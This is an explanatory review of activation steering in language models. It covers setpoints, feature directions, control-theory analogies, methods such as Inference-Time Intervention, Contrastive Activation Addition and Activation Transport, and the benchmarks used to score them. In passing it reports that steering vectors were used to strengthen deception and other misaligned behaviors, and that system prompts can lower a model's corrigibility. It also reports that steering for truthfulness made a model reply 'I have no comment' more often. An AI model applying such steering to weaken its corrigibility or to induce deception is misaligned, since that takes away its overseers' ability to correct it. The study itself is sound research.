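# Setpoints for language model activations: how steering targets are specified and how well they are met

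## Hidden states, steering and setpoints

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering the numbers inside it while it runs, without changing the prompt or the model's weights. Researchers use it to make text less toxic, more truthful or different in tone, and to study what the internal numbers represent. In the simplest versions, a researcher adds a vector of fixed size to the model's internal state without specifying where that state should end up. Other versions use an idea from control engineering, the setpoint, which is the value that some property of the internal state should have. The researcher specifies this value, and the method corrects the state's distance from it. The researcher therefore has to choose a setpoint and a unit to express it in, and the steering may miss it.

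### Hidden states

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a vector, often a list of several thousand numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen. Each layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on only one token's vector at a time. Both blocks add their output to the vector instead of overwriting it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) therefore defines the hidden state as the running sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all attention and feed-forward blocks up to and including the chosen layer. This running sum is usually called the residual stream, and the hidden state is also called an activation. After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state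 of the most recent token into probabilities for the next one. The software picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again.

This design makes adding a vector a natural way to intervene. If a researcher inserts a vector after layer 14, it is added to the sum in the same way as layer 14's own output, and every later layer takes the result as its input.

### Feature directions and feature strength

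To find a direction that stands for a property, researchers compare two sets of texts that differ mainly in that property, such as toxic and benign comments. They run each text through the model, record the hidden state of its last token after a chosen layer, and average within each set. Subtracting one average from the other gives the difference in means. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, divide this vector by its own length, which leaves a feature direction v of length one. The amount of the feature in a hidden state z is then the dot product of the two:

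feature strength = v·z

Geometrically, this is the position of z along the line through v. It can be negative.

A setpoint has no natural unit, so its value is meaningful only for a particular model and layer. Sadeghi and Becker measured how much hidden states at a middle layer vary among texts of the same class. The average variance per dimension was about 0.01 in LLaMA-3.1-8B and 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B. A feature strength of 5 would therefore be enormous in the LLaMA model and hardly noticeable in Gemma.

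Treating a property as a direction also assumes that the model represents it linearly. The strong form of this linear representation hypothesis, that every feature a network uses corresponds to a direction, has known counterexamples. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including days of the week, which lie on a circle, and the numbers in two-digit addition, which lie on a spiral. No counterexample can refute the weak form, that some features correspond to directions, because it doesn't specify which features. Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim of linearity tied to one model, layer, feature and dataset.

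A probe is a small classifier or regression trained to read a feature from hidden states, and its accuracy can depend on how the feature is defined. Their survey describes a small model trained on records of the board game Othello, in which researchers used linear probes to try to read the board from the hidden states. Probes trained to distinguish black stones from white were right only 62–75% of the time, while probes trained to distinguish "my stone" from "your stone" reached 99%.

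Setpoints depend more than a yes-or-no classifier does on the assumption that a hidden state's position along a direction measures how strongly a concept is present. A probe can separate toxic from benign text even if a hidden state halfway between the two groups is not half as toxic, or if strengths far beyond those in the sample texts no longer correspond to more toxicity.

Directions also overlap. A model has many more features to represent than its hidden state has dimensions. According to the superposition hypothesis, which *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) summarizes, the model represents them along directions that are not at right angles to one another. If the cosine between the toxicity direction and another feature's direction is 0.3, a shift of 3 along the toxicity direction changes the other feature's strength by 0.9.

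### From a thermostat to a language model

*When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) traces the ties between artificial intelligence and control theory back to Norbert Wiener's cybernetics of 1948, which made feedback the basic mechanism of self-regulating systems. The standard illustration of feedback is a household furnace, and Pearson's textbook chapter *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* opens with one. The owner sets the thermostat to 65°F, the setpoint. The thermostat measures the room temperature, and the difference between the setpoint and the measurement is the error. Heat that leaks out through the walls is a disturbance, an outside influence that the controller has to compensate for. The system is closed loop because the furnace responds to the measured temperature. A furnace on a timer that runs for the same hours whatever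 the weather is open loop.

Gain is the amount of correction per unit of error. Boyd's Stanford lecture notes, *Feedback control systems*, give the example of an electric heater that has to bring a plate to 150°F. Each watt warms the plate by one degree, so a room at 70°F requires 80 watts. If the room is at 65°F instead, the plate settles at 145°F, and an open-loop controller can't correct the error because it doesn't measure the plate's temperature. If the controller instead adds 10 watts to the 80 for every degree the plate is below 150°F, the 5-degree error shrinks by a factor of 1 + 10, to about 0.45 degrees. The error never reaches zero, because without it the controller would add no extra watts. A higher gain shrinks the remaining error further, but only within limits. Pearson gives the example of a public-address system that squeals when someone turns the amplifier up too far.

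| Term | Heating a house | Steering a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Setpoint | 65°F on the dial | a feature strength of 5 after a given layer |
| Measured value | temperature at the thermostat | v·z |
| Error | 65°F minus the measured temperature | 5 − v·z |
| Gain | extra heat per degree of error | size of the added shift per unit of error |
| Disturbance | cold weather, an open door | an unusual prompt, a chance choice of token, what other layers add |
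| Open loop | furnace on a timer | the same vector added at every step |
| Closed loop | furnace responding to the thermostat | a vector whose size depends on v·z during the run |

People disagree about which steering methods belong in the last row. In *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025) describe several common methods as proportional controllers, like Boyd's heater, with the difference in means as the error. But these methods compute that difference from averages over training texts, before the run begins. Skifstad and colleagues object that a method is open-loop if its control signals are computed offline. They are right by the table's definition, because the added vector is the same whatever hidden state the current text produces.

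Directional ablation, which Nguyen and colleagues place in the same class, differs in that its correction depends on the run. It subtracts from each hidden state that state's projection on the feature direction, so the implied setpoint is zero.

### A worked example

Two dimensions are enough to show the arithmetic. Let the feature direction be v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and let the hidden state be z = (2, 1). Its feature strength is

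v·z = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.

If the setpoint is 5, the error is 3. Adding 3v raises the strength by exactly 3:

z + 3v = (2, 1) + (1.8, 2.4) = (3.8, 3.4), and v·(3.8, 3.4) = 2.28 + 2.72 = 5.

Other shifts can also produce a strength of 5. Adding (5, 0) does so, but that vector has length 5, while 3v has length 3. Skifstad and colleagues prove that the shift along v is the unique shortest one that reaches the target. It also leaves the state's component perpendicular to v unchanged. In this example, the component along (−0.8, 0.6) is −1 both before and after the shift.

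A second hidden state, (4, 2), already has a strength of 4. A method that always adds 3v raises the strength to 7, two units past the setpoint. A method that measures the strength first calculates an error of 1 and adds v once, which brings the strength to 5. With a gain of one half, it would add only half of v and reach 4.5. Fixed addition can also fall short of the setpoint, since a state that starts at −1 reaches only 2.

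### Layers and tokens as time

A thermostat works in clock time. In a language model, time could correspond to either the sequence of layers that a single token's hidden state passes through or the sequence of tokens as the text grows. The word "trajectory" in a paper may refer to either.

Nguyen and colleagues treat the layer number as the time index, so an experiment has only as many steps as the model has layers. That is a few dozen, which is short for a theory about long-run behavior. To show an error that levels off above zero, they used a randomly initialized 150-layer network alongside the pretrained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Skifstad and colleagues also plan their corrections across layers, and reapply the same plan for each new token. Their planning does not account for the sequence of tokens, but they suggest that an extended version could treat the random choice of tokens as a disturbance.

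Errors affect the output for longer across tokens than across layers. Once the model has generated a toxic word, every later token attends to it, and correcting the activations in the next forward pass does not remove it. A controller can hold the feature strength at its setpoint in every layer, for every token, while the text still drifts in an unintended direction.

In models that control robots, steering can also vary across the time steps of the physical task. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes the usual constant steering coefficient as open loop and replaces it with one that responds at each time step to the error, which is the desired value minus the current value. For steering height, the target is twice the initial height, a quantity outside the model.

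### Three things that "tracking" can mean

When a paper reports that steering reached its target, the target may be a chosen value of the projection v·z, a probe's score computed from the hidden state, or a property of the finished text as judged by a human reader, a classifier or another language model. The internal tracking error is the gap between a setpoint and the projection or probe score measured from the hidden state. The output targeting error is the gap between a requested score and the score the finished text receives.

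Algebra gives the shift needed to reach a target projection, as the worked example shows, but the shifted state may not get the desired score from a probe. A probe with the direction (0.8, −0.6) gives the hidden state a score of 1 both before and after the shift, because its direction is at right angles to the steering direction. That case is extreme, but the two directions also differ considerably in real models. Sadeghi and Becker compared a range of directions, from the plain difference in means to a discriminant that also corrects for how widely texts of the same class vary. The best directions for detection were towards the discriminant end of this range. They scored a text with the property above one without it 96–98% of the time, compared with 60–89% for the plain difference in means.

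The order was reversed for steering. When every direction had the same side effect on unrelated text, the best truthfulness probe shifted the models' preference for true answers only 21–64% as much as the difference in means did. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference in means, so the size of the gap depends on the property.

Bringing a probe's reading to its target doesn't guarantee anything about the text. In Pearson's chapter, a new worker at a nitroglycerin factory was told to keep the thermometer reading below 300 degrees, so he held the thermometer under the cold tap while the batch overheated. Steering along a probe's own direction runs a similar risk, because it moves the hidden state along the direction the probe measures, whether or not later layers use that direction. A hidden state may carry readable information that plays no part in producing the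 output, which is why *Representation Without Control* (2026) treats reading and steering as separate tests.

In *LiSeCo*, Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024) keep a probe's reading inside an allowed range and prove that the hidden state satisfies this constraint at each layer where they intervene. They treat the resulting effect on the text as a hypothesis, which they test by scoring the text with a separate classifier. For toxicity and sentiment, this test is less independent than it could be, because they trained the probes on scores from the same classifier.

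Steering can work even when the answer cannot be decoded from the model's intermediate layers. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested this with the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to intermediate hidden states to see which words they make most likely. In 10 of 72 cases, the model responded to steering although the answer never appeared at an intermediate layer under the lens. Only 3 cases were decodable but not steerable.

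### Benchmarks and measures

Toxicity experiments usually use *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a collection of sentence openings from web text. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) reports that the collection was built from 100,000 sentences, 25,000 from each of four equal ranges of toxicity. A model continues each opening, and a classifier scores the continuation from 0 to 1. Scores above 0.5 count as toxic.

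The original protocol calls for 25 continuations per prompt. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) defines the two resulting metrics: expected maximum toxicity, which is the highest of the 25 scores averaged over prompts, and the probability that at least one of the 25 is toxic. Steering papers often report something simpler. Skifstad and colleagues draw 1,000 prompts at random and give the percentage of toxic continuations. This percentage is far lower than a figure based on the worst of 25 continuations, so the two are not comparable. In four models without steering, it was between 3.3% and 5.1%, which leaves 33 to 51 toxic texts per thousand for steering to remove. Two good methods that score 0.5% and 0.2% therefore differ by three texts per thousand.

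The scorer also matters. The original was Perspective API, a service of Google's Jigsaw unit. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) counts 61 papers that used it to evaluate language models. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will run only until December 31, 2026, after which no one can score new text with it. Many steering papers instead use a downloadable classifier built on the language model RoBERTa.

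The standard test of truthfulness is *TruthfulQA* (2021), a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A model could score perfectly on truth by declining to answer, so researchers also measure how often its answers are informative and multiply the two percentages. Skifstad and colleagues found that unsteered Gemma-2-2B gave truthful answers 50.62% of the time and informative answers 96.08% of the time, for a product of 48.64%. Fine-tuned language models rate the answers. The original truthfulness judge agreed with human raters in 90–96% of validation cases, and the informativeness judge agreed with them in 86.3% of cases on answers from one unfamiliar family of models. A gain of two or three points is therefore smaller than the judges' error rate. Later papers often use other judge models, whose accuracy needs a separate check.

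The remaining measures are used to check whether steering has damaged the text. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, token by token, and a sharp rise after steering usually means that the writing has become unnatural. Cheng and Amo Alonso compute it with a model from a different family than the one they steer, because language models tend to assign higher probability to their own output. Low perplexity does not prove quality, since a text that repeats one phrase is very easy to predict. Some papers therefore add Dist scores, which fall when a text repeats word sequences.

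Researchers use MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam in school and professional subjects, to test whether steering has harmed knowledge unrelated to the target. It can reveal damage that a toxicity score does not measure. In one comparison by Skifstad and colleagues, a fixed addition cut Gemma-2-2B's toxic continuations from 4.16% to 1.10% but also lowered its MMLU score from 54.54% to 35.78%.

A judge model assigns coherence scores by grading the steered text on a scale that researchers describe in a prompt. It can also grade the presence of a trait or topic. These scores are easy to collect and can reflect faults that perplexity misses, but scores from different judges or prompts are not directly comparable.

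## Adding a fixed amount along a truthfulness direction

Three methods published in 2023 set the pattern for much later work on activation steering. Each finds a vector that represents a property, multiplies it by a strength coefficient, and adds the result to the model's activations as it generates text. Researchers choose the coefficient by trying several and scoring the text each one produces, rather than by using a setpoint.

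In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) found that a probe reading LLaMA-7B's activations was right about 40 percentage points more often on TruthfulQA than the model's own answers were. The comparison somewhat favors the probe, which would be right half the time by guessing. Still, they concluded that the model held information about truth that its answers didn't reflect, and they tried to strengthen that information while the model was running.

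### How Inference-Time Intervention works

The method steers attention heads rather than the whole hidden state. An attention block contains several heads that work in parallel. Each head produces a short vector, and the block projects these vectors and adds the results to the residual stream.

Li and colleagues looked for the heads that carry information about truth by pairing TruthfulQA's 817 questions with true and false answers, which gave 5,918 question-answer pairs. They ran each pair through the model and recorded every head's output at the last token. Then they trained one linear probe per head on four fifths of the data and measured its accuracy on the rest. Many heads did no better than chance, but the best one, in layer 14, reached 83.3%. They ranked the heads by this accuracy and steered only the top K.

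Each selected head then needs a direction and a step size. For the direction v, Li and colleagues used the difference in means between true and false answers. For the step size they measured σ, the standard deviation of the head's outputs along v, and multiplied it by the strength coefficient α:

steered output = original output + α·σ·v

Scaling by σ makes each head's shift proportional to how much its outputs vary along its direction, so one coefficient has a comparable meaning in every head. If α is 15, a head with a σ of 0.2 gets a shift of 3, and a head with a σ of 0.05 gets a shift of 0.75. The intervention repeats these shifts for every token the model generates.

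Without steering, the product of truthfulness and informativeness was 30.5%. With the best coefficient for each direction, steering along the difference in means raised it to 42.3%, and steering along the probe's direction raised it to 34.8%. This is an early example of the gap between how well a direction reads a property and how well it steers it, which Sadeghi and Becker later measured.

### The sweep and its results

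Li and colleagues had no theoretical argument for the best K or α, so they swept both, using 81 questions to fit and validate. The product of truthfulness and informativeness rose and then fell as the intervention grew stronger. They chose K = 48 heads and α = 15 after weighing several scores, including how far steering had moved the model's next-token probabilities. They advise users to find their own α by trial and error, and to set it higher if they care more about avoiding falsehoods than about getting helpful answers.

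A shift of 15 standard deviations is far beyond the normal variation of a head's output. The model still works because each head adds only a little to the running sum. When Li and colleagues shifted the heads by 20 standard deviations in random directions, the combined score barely changed, from 30.5% to 31.2%.

The table gives the main results. Alpaca and Vicuna are versions of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions. The informativeness column is the product divided by the truthfulness score.

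| Model | Truthful (%) | Informative (%) | Product (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 31.6 → 49.1 | 97 → 89 | 30.5 → 43.5 |
| Alpaca | 32.7 → 66.6 | 99 → 98 | 32.5 → 65.1 |
| Vicuna | 55.6 → 88.6 | 93 → 84 | 51.5 → 74.0 |

Alpaca gained the most truthfulness and lost almost no informativeness. Vicuna became the most truthful of the three models but lost nine points of informativeness, and its average error in predicting ordinary web text rose from 2.63 to 3.36.

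Informativeness falls because the prompt includes an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain, and such a reply counts as true. Steering improved the answer to what happens if you smash a mirror, changing it from seven years of bad luck to the pieces breaking. But when asked which dessert all humans agree is the healthiest and most delicious, the steered model replaced "chocolate" with "I have no comment". Such replies became more frequent as α grew, so tuning α for truthfulness alone would produce a model that declines to answer.

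Putting a few sample questions with true answers into LLaMA's prompt produced a combined score of 49.5%, higher than steering's 43.5%, and using both raised it to 51.4%. Later steering papers report TruthfulQA scores from other models and judges, so those scores are not comparable with these. With the same directions and coefficient, steering also raised LLaMA's accuracy from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU.

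### Two prompts, or several hundred

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) describes Activation Addition, a method that needs far less data. It runs two contrasting prompts such as "Love" and "Hate" through the model, subtracts one set of hidden states from the other at a chosen layer, multiplies the difference by a coefficient and adds it to the hidden states of the user's prompt. With the "Love" minus "Hate" vector, the model continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful". With a vector made from the word "weddings" and a blank prompt, added at the best layer, GPT-2-XL mentioned weddings in more than 90% of its continuations, compared with about 2% without steering.

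The wedding vector worked with a coefficient of 1. The first version of the paper, *Activation Addition*, gives 3 to 15 as typical and describes a grid search over coefficients and layers. These coefficients are not directly comparable, because each multiplies a vector whose length depends on the two prompts. Steering reduced toxicity modestly. In OPT, the average toxicity score fell from 0.134 to 0.112, while perplexity rose from 8.9 to 13.8. In LLaMA-3, the toxicity score fell from 0.114 to 0.108, with almost no loss of fluency.

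The two prompts in a single pair also differ in accidental ways. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, reduced this noise by averaging over hundreds of pairs. Each pair is a multiple-choice question that appears twice, once followed by the letter of the answer that shows the behavior and once by the other letter. They recorded the hidden state at the letter, averaged the differences between the two versions, and added the resulting vector at every token after the user's prompt. They chose the layer first, with coefficients fixed at −1 and 1, and then tried a narrow range of coefficients at that layer, because large ones degraded the text.

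Within that range the method worked for most of the seven behaviors they tested. In Llama 2 13B Chat, the average probability of the answer that showed hallucination was 0.42, 0.54 and 0.78 at coefficients of −1, 0 and 1. Sycophancy was an exception, since adding the vector lowered its score from 0.63 to 0.60.

### Why none of them has a target

Adding a fixed multiple of v raises every feature strength by the same amount, so the average moves but the spread stays the same. If α is 15, two head outputs that start one standard deviation below and one above the average will end 14 and 16 standard deviations above the original average. Nguyen and colleagues do find an implied target in such methods, but it applies to averages over a dataset, which the next section covers.

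Inference-Time Intervention uses no feedback. The total shift in each layer is one constant vector, which stays the same however truthful the current state already is. Li and colleagues point out that a developer can therefore add this vector to the model's bias terms, the constants that the layer already adds to its output, so the edited model runs at the original speed.

Panickssery and colleagues added the same vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, with a coefficient of 1 each time, and varied the system prompt. The probability of the corrigible answer was 0.83 without a system prompt, 0.93 with one that encouraged corrigibility and 0.59 with one that discouraged it. How corrigible the model will be therefore depends on the system prompt as well as the coefficient.

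Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, call a method standardized if the same parameter value produces the same degree of the behavior on every prompt. Contrastive activation addition is not standardized. To set a value instead of shifting it, a method has to subtract the state's current projection on the direction and add the desired amount. Marshall and colleagues don't treat this as better in every case, since someone who only wants to bias a model towards a behavior may prefer the shift, which preserves the differences between inputs.

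### The rise and fall of the response

Without a target, the coefficient has to be chosen from the response curve, a plot of the measured behavior against the coefficient. Bas and Novak (2025) made the broadest study of the curve's shape in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviors in five categories: personality traits, misaligned behaviors such as deception, personas such as pirates, public figures such as Marie Curie, and style and format. For each behavior, they wrote five prompts that encouraged it and five that didn't, combined each with 20 questions, and took the difference in means at layer 15. They tried coefficients from 1 to 20, and GPT-4.1 graded the answers from 0 to 100 for the trait, coherence and relevance to the question.

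As the steering coefficient increased, trait scores rose, peaked at low to moderate values and then fell. Coherence and relevance fell throughout, to nearly zero at the largest coefficients. Coherence averaged 49.3 across all steering trials, compared with about 88 when Bas and Novak told the model in its prompt whom to imitate. The steering average may include coefficients that nobody would choose after a sweep, so it probably overstates the loss of coherence at a well-tuned setting.

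A minority of behaviors, mostly ones that resemble formatting, kept improving as the coefficient grew, plausibly because text can follow a rule such as double spacing even when it no longer makes sense. Within this group, steering produced double spacing well but often produced capital letters less reliably than a prompt did.

The differences between the other categories are harder to interpret. Steering scored 90.8 on personality traits, compared with 87.9 for prompting the same model, but only 51.4 on public figures, compared with 89.1 for prompting. Bas and Novak conclude that steering can strengthen a disposition but can't supply biographical knowledge. In their coefficient experiment, however, personality traits peaked lower than personas, whereas in the comparison with prompting, traits scored 90.8 and personas 67.1. The general shape of the curve is therefore better supported than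 the ranking of categories. All these results also come from one model, one layer and one judge, and the judge might give higher scores to exaggerated performances.

Other work finds the same collapse in newer models. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports a test that steered the first 16 layers of Qwen3.5-27B at once. All 313 responses were coherent at a steering strength of 1, but only 63 were coherent at a strength of 3, and only 4 at a strength of 5. Incoherent answers also tend to be wrong. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026), which steers individual learned features, found an accuracy of 30–35% among the least coherent answers and 70–90% among the most coherent.

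*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) gives a theoretical account of which coefficients work well. A good coefficient lies in the range where increasing it still raises the probabilities of words related to the target concept but has begun to lower those of unrelated words.

Strengthening a trait usually makes text less coherent, so comparing two methods at arbitrary coefficients means little. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) therefore sets a required level of coherence before comparing methods, and finds the coefficient that meets it by binary search. The search starts with the interval from 0 to 10 and tests the midpoint. It moves up if the text is more coherent than required and down if it is less, and stops when the interval is narrower than 0.01. The target is the average quality of the text, not the amount of the trait. A later section covers how to choose coefficients that produce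 a requested amount of the trait.

### An intermediate optimum for confidence

An intermediate strength can also work best for a different reason, as a study of overconfidence shows. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, had two models with 3 billion parameters answer factual questions and then state their confidence from 0 to 99. They looked for cases in which a model was confidently wrong and became less confident when they replaced its answer with the correct one. They averaged the difference in activations between the two versions to get an overconfidence vector for each of ten model components. They then subtracted a fraction of these vectors, between 0 and 1, as the model stated its confidence.

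The measure was expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, Qwen2.5-3B's error fell from 0.492 to 0.111 at a strength of 0.5, then rose to 0.170 at 0.8. Llama-3.2-3B's error fell from 0.570 to 0.020 at a strength of 0.6 and was 0.031 at 0.8.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that stronger steering disrupts other parts of the model's confidence estimate, or that the average vector fits individual cases only roughly, so a larger multiple magnifies the misfit. But calibration error would rise again even if steering worked perfectly, because a model pushed too far becomes underconfident. Qwen's scores at 0.8 fit this explanation. Its calibration error and its Brier score, the mean squared gap between confidence and correctness, were both 0.170, as they would be if the model gave almost every answer a confidence near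 zero and was right 17% of the time.

The best coefficient also depends on the measure. Llama's calibration error was lowest at 0.6, but its Brier score was lowest at 0.5.

### Steering longer texts

Multiple-choice tests can miss damage that appears in longer writing. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered 13 models as they summarized conversations, news articles and scientific papers, using coefficients from −5 to 5. At moderate coefficients, the effect increased consistently with the coefficient. On news articles, the average sentiment of Llama 1B's summaries was −0.55, −0.30, −0.08, 0.20 and 0.79 at coefficients of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2.

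When the steering coefficient went beyond 2 in either direction, quality fell substantially in all models. The summaries first included invented facts that suited the steering, such as happy events that were not in the article. At still higher coefficients, they broke down into repeated words. The invented facts are more dangerous in practice, because the text still reads well and a fluency measure may not detect the problem. Larger models withstood higher coefficients.

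Toxicity barely changed until the coefficient reached about 2, and by then the text was already deteriorating. Braun and colleagues attribute this to the models' safety training. For a property like this, the sweep may find no coefficient that gives both the desired behavior and readable text.

Prompting harmed the summaries less than steering did, and in the larger models it gave as much control. Combining the two worked best. In Gemma 12B, steering with a coefficient of 0.5 and a suitable prompt shifted sentiment about as far as steering alone with a coefficient of 1.5.

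### Which hidden states to take the direction from

The result depends on where the vector comes from as well as on the coefficient. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) notes that contrasting sets of prompts often differ in length, syntax and format as well as the intended concept, so the vector may encode those differences too. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) compares hidden states recorded from text that already shows the behavior with those recorded just before the model produces it.

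The study used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and 20 targets, including mentioning a given thing, writing in a given style, refusing, and giving nonsensical answers. To make a model use emojis, for example, it could record the model's states on one of three texts: an instruction to use emojis plus a question, the same text followed by an emoji-filled answer, or the answer alone. It took either the last token's state or the average over all tokens. It added the vector in the same way each time and used the same search to find the best layer and coefficient for each source of states. A steered answer counted as a success if it showed the target and remained readable.

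| Text the model reads | Last token | Average over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Instruction, question and answer | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | 0.216 | 0.198 |

The best source contains no example of the behavior. At its last token, the model has processed the instruction and is about to answer. Text consisting entirely of the behavior did worst. These scores are the best from a search, so they overstate what a user would get from one preselected setting. But the gap between the best and worst sources remained when Ye and colleagues chose the settings on separate questions.

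The source that includes the answer still achieved a competitive score of 0.426. Ye and colleagues argue that this is because a model partway through an emoji-filled answer is also about to write more emojis, so the average picks up some of the same preparation. They checked this with tasks in which the behavior ends as soon as it appears, such as giving the antonym of "big". States recorded just before "small" steered far better than an average over text that contained it. When they removed the component along a direction computed from states before the behavior from the answer-based vectors, success fell from 0.521 to 0.305 in Gemma and from 0.527 to 0.334 in Qwen. This shows that the answer-based vectors depend on a component they share with the better source, but not that the component represents only preparation.

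States recorded just before the behavior also contain much that has nothing to do with it. Suppose the prompt asks for sentences about dogs, gives some examples, and ends with a new question and the unfinished answer "During the week, I feel less stressed with my". The last hidden state reflects the expected word "dog", but also the question, the chat format and the grammar of the sentence. Ye and colleagues' remedy, tail subtraction, runs the final question and unfinished answer again without the instruction and examples, and subtracts:

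source vector = state after the full prompt − state after the ending alone

Averaging these differences raised Gemma's success rate to 0.863, compared with 0.601 for ordinary subtraction of negative examples and 0.288 for no subtraction. The corresponding figures were 0.725, 0.584 and 0.406 for Qwen, and 0.546, 0.348 and 0.168 for Llama.

The results from Ye and colleagues suggest that the end of a completed answer, where Inference-Time Intervention reads its directions, is the less promising place, although they did not test attention heads. Contrastive activation addition reads at the answer letter, after the model has the choice but before it has written any justification. A better source would make either of these 2023 methods more effective, but both would still shift activations without a stated endpoint.

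### The case for and against a fixed addition

The strongest argument for adding a fixed vector is how few resources it needs. Panickssery and colleagues computed a vector in under five minutes on one graphics processor, while fine-tuning the 7B model took ten minutes on two. Activation Addition needs only a pair of prompts. The side effects can also be small at moderate coefficients. With contrastive activation addition, the average probability of correct MMLU answers was between 0.57 and 0.65, compared with 0.63 without steering.

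Setting activations to a fixed value can also work less well than shifting them by a fixed amount. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the ten components' outputs with fixed averages, Llama's calibration error fell by 96.9% on PopQA but by only 3.1% on MMLU, where the best fixed shift reduced it by about 57%. However, they replaced the entire outputs, not just the part along the overconfidence direction, so this intervention is harsher than setting the strength of one feature.

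The main argument against adding a fixed amount is that a coefficient found in one setting is a poor guide to the best one in another. In Li and colleagues' comparison of directions, the best α ranged from 5 to 20. Bas and Novak found that vectors built from more examples tolerated higher coefficients. They also found practically no correlation (−0.045) between the separation of positive and negative examples and how well steering worked. A new model, behavior or set of examples therefore requires a new sweep of coefficients, which yields one compromise value for all inputs.

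Braun and colleagues tried a simple remedy for this last problem. Before each addition, they projected the current hidden state onto the line through the averages of the negative and positive examples. If it already lay beyond the positive average, they added nothing. This reduced the damage to the text but also weakened the control. The check makes the method closed loop, but it only turns the addition on or off, so a state just short of the threshold still gets the full amount.

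## Matching the average of a target dataset

A steering method can take its setpoint from example texts that show the wanted behavior. It averages the hidden states the model produces on those texts, then shifts the model's hidden states during steering until their average matches. This gives steering a natural stopping point, which a multiple of a steering vector lacks. The researcher picks the setpoint indirectly, by choosing the texts, and it has the same units as the model's hidden states.

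### Activation Transport

In *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024) treat steering as moving one distribution onto another. To reduce toxicity, they run hundreds of toxic and non-toxic sentences through the model and average each sentence's activations over its tokens. This gives a toxic and a non-toxic set of values for each coordinate of a layer's output. They then handle each coordinate separately.

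The simpler version, Mean-AcT, adds the difference between the two averages. If a is the current value, m_a the toxic average and m_b the non-toxic average, the transported value is

T(a) = a + (m_b − m_a)

This is the same kind of vector that contrastive activation addition uses. The new part is the strength coefficient λ, which mixes the old value with the transported one:

steered value = (1 − λ)·a + λ·T(a)

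At λ = 0 nothing changes, and at λ = 1 the toxic average equals the non-toxic average. The coefficient of 15 in Inference-Time Intervention does not indicate how far the average moves toward a target.

Linear-AcT matches the spread of the target values as well as their average, using a straight line, T(a) = ωa + β. Rodríguez and colleagues sort the source and target values, pair them in order from smallest to largest, and fit the line by least squares. The pairing comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible. In one dimension, the most efficient plan keeps the values in order.

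Suppose the toxic values are 1, 2 and 3 and the non-toxic values are 4, 6 and 8. Mean-AcT adds 4 to each toxic value and gets 5, 6 and 7, which has the right average but too little spread. Linear-AcT uses ω = 2 and β = 2 and gets 4, 6 and 8. The formula for ω printed in the paper has the wrong denominator, which would give ω = 0.5 here and shrink the spread. Measurements on Gemma-2-2B show that the two spreads do differ in real models.

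With Linear-AcT, the correction therefore depends on the current activation. In this example, it adds 3 to a value of 1 and 5 to a value of 3. The line is fixed in advance, so for a given λ a developer can fold it into the preceding linear layer without adding computation. When the aim is to remove a property, Rodríguez and colleagues leave unchanged any value outside the range they saw in the toxic samples, because they have no data to support the fit there.

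If the target average is the right setpoint, λ = 1 should work best, and for toxicity it did. In Gemma-2-2B, the share of toxic continuations fell from 4.17% to 0.54% with Mean-AcT and 0.56% with Linear-AcT. In Llama-3-8B, it fell from 5.80% to 1.38% and 1.35%, respectively. MMLU scores fell by less than two points. λ = 1 also worked best on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, where Llama-3-8B's accuracy rose from 25.5% to 32.9% with Mean-AcT and 33.2% with Linear-AcT.

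The results were different when the goal was to make a model write about a chosen concept. Rodríguez and colleagues tested seven concepts, with 700 sentences for each, and used a judge model to check the output for the concept. Linear-AcT worked best near λ = 1, where the judge found the concept in 87% of sentences. Mean-AcT worked best at about λ = 2.5, far past the target average. An average hidden state can therefore be the wrong target for producing the desired text, even when steering can reach it.

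An average can also mislead when the target texts fall into two clusters, because it lies between them, where there may be no real texts. Handling each coordinate separately can also produce combinations of values that never occur together in the target texts.

### Estimating one layer at a time

A shift at one layer changes the input to every later layer. Suppose the toxic and non-toxic averages differ by 3 at layer 10 and by 3 at layer 11. After steering closes the gap at layer 10, the gap at layer 11 may be only 1. Adding the original 3 at layer 11 would overshoot by 2.

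Rodríguez and colleagues avoid this by estimating the maps in order. They estimate the first layer's map, rerun the sentences with that map applied, estimate the second layer's map from the new activations, and continue through the network. The extra computation is done only once, before the model is used.

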